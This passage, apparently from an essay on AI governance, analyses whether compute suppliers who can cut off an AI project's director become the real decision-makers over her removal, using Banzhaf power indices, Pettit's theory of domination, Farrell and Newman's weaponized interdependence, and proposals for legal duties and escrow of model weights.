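A host country could still break the agreement and seize the site, and the council would have no army to take it back. The council would then have to rely on its data centres in other countries, much as Lilienthal's group expected the Atomic Development Authority to rely on its remaining plants.

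## Do those who can cut off compute become the real removers?

Whatever a host agreement promises, the council cannot cut off the director's compute by itself. It needs the help of a supplier, which here means any cloud provider, chip company or government able to do so. A critic could argue that this makes the supplier the real remover:

1. A removal that needs a supplier's cooperation fails if the supplier refuses, so the supplier has a veto.
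2. A supplier that can cut off compute whenever it likes can also punish a director whom nobody has dismissed.
3. A supplier answers to its shareholders or to the voters of one country, and not to everyone whom the AI system affects.

On this view, the council's vote takes effect only if a supplier agrees with it, so the supplier makes the final decision without having any right to. The argument is hard to answer when the supplier is a government, but weaker when the supplier is a company that has to obey a court.

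### What a supplier's veto is worth

Suppose the council has three members who decide by majority, and one supplier must also agree to cut off the director. The Banzhaf index measures how much power this arrangement gives each member and the supplier. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, used it in 1965 to show that three municipalities on a New York county board had votes that could never change a result.

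Each of the four parties can say yes or no, which makes 16 combinations. The removal succeeds in only four, when the supplier and at least two members say yes. In all four, the supplier could reverse the result by switching to no. Any one member could reverse it in only two, because the vote passes without her when both of the others are in favour. Of these ten decisive switches, the supplier has four, or 40%, and each member has two, or 20%.

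A director might also run a complete copy of the system with each of two suppliers, so that both would have to cut her off to stop it. If the system instead needs both suppliers to run, for instance because one provides the chips and the other the only network connection, either supplier could stop it alone.

| Arrangement | Each supplier's share | Each member's share | Combinations in which the removal succeeds |
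|---|---|---|---|
| Council alone | – | 33% | 4 of 8 |
| One supplier must act | 40% | 20% | 4 of 16 |
| Two suppliers, both must act | 29% | 14% | 4 of 32 |
| Two suppliers, either can stop the system | 15% | 23% | 12 of 32 |

If both suppliers must act to stop a director, a hostile supplier cannot stop a lawful one on its own. But either supplier can keep a dismissed director in place by refusing to act, so the share of combinations in which removal succeeds is half what it is with one supplier.

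Suppose, more realistically, that each supplier has a 10% chance of refusing to enforce a valid dismissal and a 10% chance of wanting to cut off a lawful director, and that they decide independently. With one supplier, each risk is 10%. If two suppliers must both act, the chance that a valid dismissal fails rises to 19%, while the chance of a wrongful shutdown falls to 1%. If either supplier can stop the system alone, the chance of a failed dismissal is 1% and the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 19%.

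Three suppliers could reduce both dangers to about 3% if the system stops when any two act but keeps running when only one does. Locks on chips could work this way. This is harder to arrange with cloud providers, because any one of them may have enough chips to keep the model running.

The index leaves out many differences between suppliers. It counts every combination equally, so a company that nearly always obeys court orders gets the same 40% as one that decides by tossing a coin. It also doesn't account for delay, even though the director may need only a week.

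Finally, it treats the suppliers as independent. If the United States can give orders to two American cloud providers, they act as one and the United States in effect holds the 40%. If it is also one of the council's three members, it has 60% and the other two members have 20% each, because no removal can succeed without the United States and it needs only one of them to agree.

### Punishing a director whom nobody has dismissed

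A supplier can use its veto only after the council has voted, but it can threaten a director at any time. A chip company might hint that deliveries would slow down unless a lawfully serving director stopped buying from its competitor. The director might even guess what the company wanted and drop the competitor before anyone made a threat, and then no court or journalist would hear of it.

In *Domination and Subordination*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) starts his account of a person's domination with particular choices, each with a set of options that are up to the chooser. For example, the director can buy from the competitor or not. In Pettit's theory, the chip company dominates her in that choice if it has an uncontrolled power to interfere with it, even if it never uses that power. He says in Prospect's *Just freedom* that, however nice the other person is, freedom requires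 that "you do not live under their power".

When judging a supplier's contract, it helps to consider the director's decisions one at a time. A supplier that may suspend service only for unpaid bills can't use the threat of suspension to influence her safety policy, but one that may suspend it for any reason can use that threat to influence any decision she makes.

Pettit also holds that an obstacle counts against people's freedom only if it is not subject to their own will. A man who gives a friend his car keys before a party, and asks her to keep them until morning, has not lost his freedom to her. Similarly, the council could use the compute contract to require the provider to cut off a dismissed director, while keeping the right to change that clause. The council would then control the provider's power, and the director would have accepted that arrangement when she took the job. If the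 provider instead acted on its own opinion of her, nobody would control its power.

Some philosophers think this idea of domination is too broad, because almost any large group could band together against almost anyone, which would leave nobody free. An electricity company has the means to cut off any household. But in most places the law makes it serve everyone who pays and give notice before disconnecting anyone, and on Pettit's view an outside check like this prevents domination. AI developers have little such protection beyond what they negotiate.

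The freedom of the people who depend on the director's system is at stake as well as her own. If nobody can remove her, they live under her unchecked power, and a supplier able to stop her may be their only protection. But they would gain little if the supplier then had the same unchecked power over the system.

### How governments use the hubs of a network

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, partly because new users gain most by joining the service that others already use. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (they call this the panopticon effect) and shut others out (the chokepoint effect).

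One of their two main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions. In November 2018 SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks under American pressure, although the European Union opposed the American sanctions. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) uses a definition that covers any "actor" exploiting its place in a network, which would include a chip company acting for itself.

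According to Farrell and Newman, a state that wants to create a chokepoint needs both jurisdiction over the hub and laws or agencies that let it order the hub to exclude someone. The United States had both in finance. It had no such laws or agencies for the internet, so it could collect data from American internet companies but could not make them shut others out.

The US government's power over AI is similarly uneven. It can use its licensing system to stop chip deliveries to a foreign buyer, but no statute allowed Hegseth to make military contractors drop Anthropic. A council that relied on Washington could therefore cut off a director abroad more easily than one in California.

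Farrell and Newman expect that states may have to coordinate when several of them share control of the hubs. This applies to data centres, since a director whom American providers turn away might rent in another country. It applies less to chip production, where either the Dutch or the Taiwanese government could halt the supply of the most advanced chips on its own.

Using a chokepoint also weakens it. Farrell and Newman thought the ban on ZTE had apparently led the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. They thought losing allies was a greater danger, because European states control some hubs or could credibly build alternatives. If a government cuts off lawful directors for its own purposes, AI projects will have reason to move out of its reach, and it will have less leverage when the council needs its help.

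### Whom suppliers answer to

Suppliers are accountable to somebody, but seldom for how they treat an international council or its director. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability as a relationship in which some actors have a recognised right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and punish them if they have not. Those actors also need information and some means of punishment. Unilateral force is not accountability, even when those who use it say it is. A cloud company that cuts off a director because it thinks she is dangerous is therefore not holding her accountable, unless a contract or a law gives it that role.

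If the company refuses to enforce her dismissal, it may break no standard, because nothing obliged it to help. The council mostly has to take the company's word for how many chips she is using. Shareholders could punish the managers, but they may be pleased that the company has kept a large customer. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect stockholders to object to conduct that benefits a firm at outsiders' expense. Bad publicity can hurt a company with a well-known consumer brand, such as Amazon or Google, but it matters less to one that builds data centres for a handful of clients.

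A democratic government has to face courts and voters, but only its own citizens can vote. Grant and Keohane warn that even democracies are biased against noncitizens. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and few of them would choose a president based on how he treated an AI council. Other states can criticise a powerful government or refuse to cooperate with it, but they usually cannot punish it.

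Grant and Keohane named the World Trade Organization (WTO) as the main exception, because powerful states had let it rule on their conduct. The United States later blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which lost its quorum in December 2019.

However, the critic's demand that suppliers answer to everyone affected is too strict. Grant and Keohane point out that, by this standard, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They also find no global public with institutions for judging anyone.

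The council would fail the test too, since it answers to the governments that created it. But unlike a cloud provider, it has a mandate to judge the director. The governments gave it that mandate, and they can cut its budget or replace their delegates if it judges badly.

Courts, contracts and competitors restrain suppliers, but they work much better against a wrongful cutoff than against a wrongful refusal to cut someone off. A director whose provider cuts her off can sue under the contract for her losses and look for another provider. If a provider keeps serving a dismissed director, the council may have no contract to sue on, because the project signed the agreement. Competition doesn't help the council either, because each additional provider is another that might serve her.

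### Stopping one director and choosing the next

A supplier that stops a system can influence the choice of its next director by rejecting candidates. It does not choose the director merely by stopping the system, just as the United States did not choose ZTE's new board. But if it promises to restore service only under the third person on the council's list, the council can either accept her or leave the data centre idle.

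Catholic monarchs once had a similar power over the election of popes. In 1903 a cardinal from Kraków announced the Austrian emperor's veto against Mariano Rampolla, who had led the early ballots. The cardinals elected Giuseppe Sarto instead, though historians disagree about whether Rampolla would otherwise have won. Sarto, as Pius X, abolished the veto the following year. By custom, a monarch could exclude only one candidate in each election, so he could not keep vetoing candidates until only his favourite was left. A supplier has no such limit unless a contract or law sets one.

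Some suppliers could also keep the system running under someone else's control. A company that has the weights and the right to use them, as Microsoft apparently did with OpenAI's models in 2023, can offer a working system to the person it wants in charge.

### How far a supplier resembles a sheriff

Every legal order depends on people who could refuse to enforce it. When an American court orders a tenant to leave, a sheriff's deputy usually has to enforce the order, but the court still makes the decision. The council's defenders could likewise argue that a supplier who cuts off compute on the council's orders is only enforcing the council's decision.

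Sheriffs occasionally refuse to carry out court orders. In October 2008 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, which includes Chicago, stopped carrying out evictions in foreclosure cases. Banks were sending his deputies to homes where tenants had paid their rent and knew nothing of the landlord's default. A judge could have held Dart in contempt, but the court agreed to stronger safeguards for tenants, and he resumed evictions later that month. His refusal exposed an injustice, but it did not give him the power to decide who owned the houses.

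A cloud provider, like a sheriff, has the means to carry out a decision but no authority to make it. It would not have to judge the merits of the decision. A sheriff checks that the court's order looks valid and is then generally safe from a lawsuit, even if a higher court later reverses the judgment. A provider could act on a court's certificate with similar protection.

The comparison fails when the enforcer refuses to act. A creditor can sue a sheriff who wrongly fails to act, and someone stronger can step in. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a Little Rock high school, in defiance of a federal court. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in the army. The council has nobody to send, and although it can ask a government for help, that government may side with the supplier or be the supplier.

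A sheriff also has no stake in who lives in the house, whereas a provider may own part of the project or compete with it. A sheriff who evicts a tenant without a court order breaks the law, but a provider that switches off its own machines may at worst be breaking a contract. And a sheriff can complete the eviction by handing the house to its owner, while a provider can hand over the project only if the successor can use the account and decrypt the weights.

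### Legal duties on suppliers

Sastry and colleagues argue that cloud companies should not have discretion over who gets compute, because the companies profit from granting too much access. They would rather have access set by regulation and enforced by the companies, as happens when the law shuts down an online drug market. In 2024 they thought that compute providers did not seem to use their power for political purposes, but might in future. That was already debatable after Parler, and became more so when Microsoft restricted the Israeli intelligence unit.

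Other industries already have duties of this kind. Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to airlines, which must refuse to board certain passengers, and to banks, which must verify their customers and act against illicit payments.

For the council, the law would have to require suppliers to cut off a director once a named court certifies that the council has validly dismissed her, and forbid them from cutting off a director over her policies without such a certificate. Suppliers could still respond to unpaid bills, a fire or a cyberattack.

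The two duties should carry penalties of similar size. Banks risk enormous fines for serving a forbidden customer and seldom pay anything for turning away a lawful one, so some drop whole groups of customers who might be risky. A provider with the same incentives might cut off a lawful director after the first doubtful letter.

If the supplier always obeyed, certification would transfer its veto to the certifying court, along with its 40% in the three-member example. This would still be an improvement, because the court would check only the council's voting procedure, as under the host agreement, and would explain its answer in public. But if the supplier could refuse without consequences, the council would face two vetoes and be worse off than before.

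Contracts could create these duties without new legislation. Under a 1958 convention, courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitration awards without re-examining the merits, apart from a few exceptions such as public policy. If the council signed every compute contract and each named the same arbitrators, the council could take their award to court in any country where a supplier did business. The award would not bind a chip company that had not signed one of these contracts.

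A statute could apply to that company, but the legislature that passed it could repeal it. A government might claim emergency powers to override a contract or a court's certificate. Legal duties can therefore make a company act much like a sheriff, but they protect the council far less from the state, which makes and enforces the law.

Requiring suppliers to give reasons would provide some of the information needed to hold them accountable. Within a day of cutting off a director's compute, or refusing to, a supplier should state what it did, who asked for it and which rule it relied on. Refusals should count as decisions, because otherwise a supplier could protect a director by never answering requests to cut her off.

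Heim and colleagues recommend separating customer verification from enforcement. A provider could then report what the director was running and leave the consequences to the court. Sastry and colleagues add judicial review, public reports, whistleblower protection and a review of the controls at least once a year. If a government had privately threatened a provider, the council might find out only from a whistleblower.

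Time limits would stop a temporary cutoff from becoming permanent through neglect. If a supplier acted in an emergency without a certificate, the cutoff could lapse after 72 hours unless a court extended it. A cutoff that enforced a certified dismissal should have no fixed end, because otherwise the director could wait for it to expire. It could last until her successor took over, and the court could check each month that the council was trying to install one.

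The successor would still need a working model. The project could regularly deposit its weights, code and operating instructions with an independent custodian, much as software companies deposit source code for their customers in case they go bankrupt. The custodian would hold the encrypted files and the court would hold the keys, so neither could run the model alone. The certificate that cut off the director would also release the files and keys to her successor. Because a director could deposit a damaged copy, independent engineers would occasionally have to load the deposited model under the court's supervision and compare its answers with those of the live system.

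A deposited copy gives thieves another target and does nothing about copies the director has made herself. The custodian should not be a supplier, because a cloud provider that had the chips and the files, and somehow got the keys, could stop the director and restart the system under anyone it chose.
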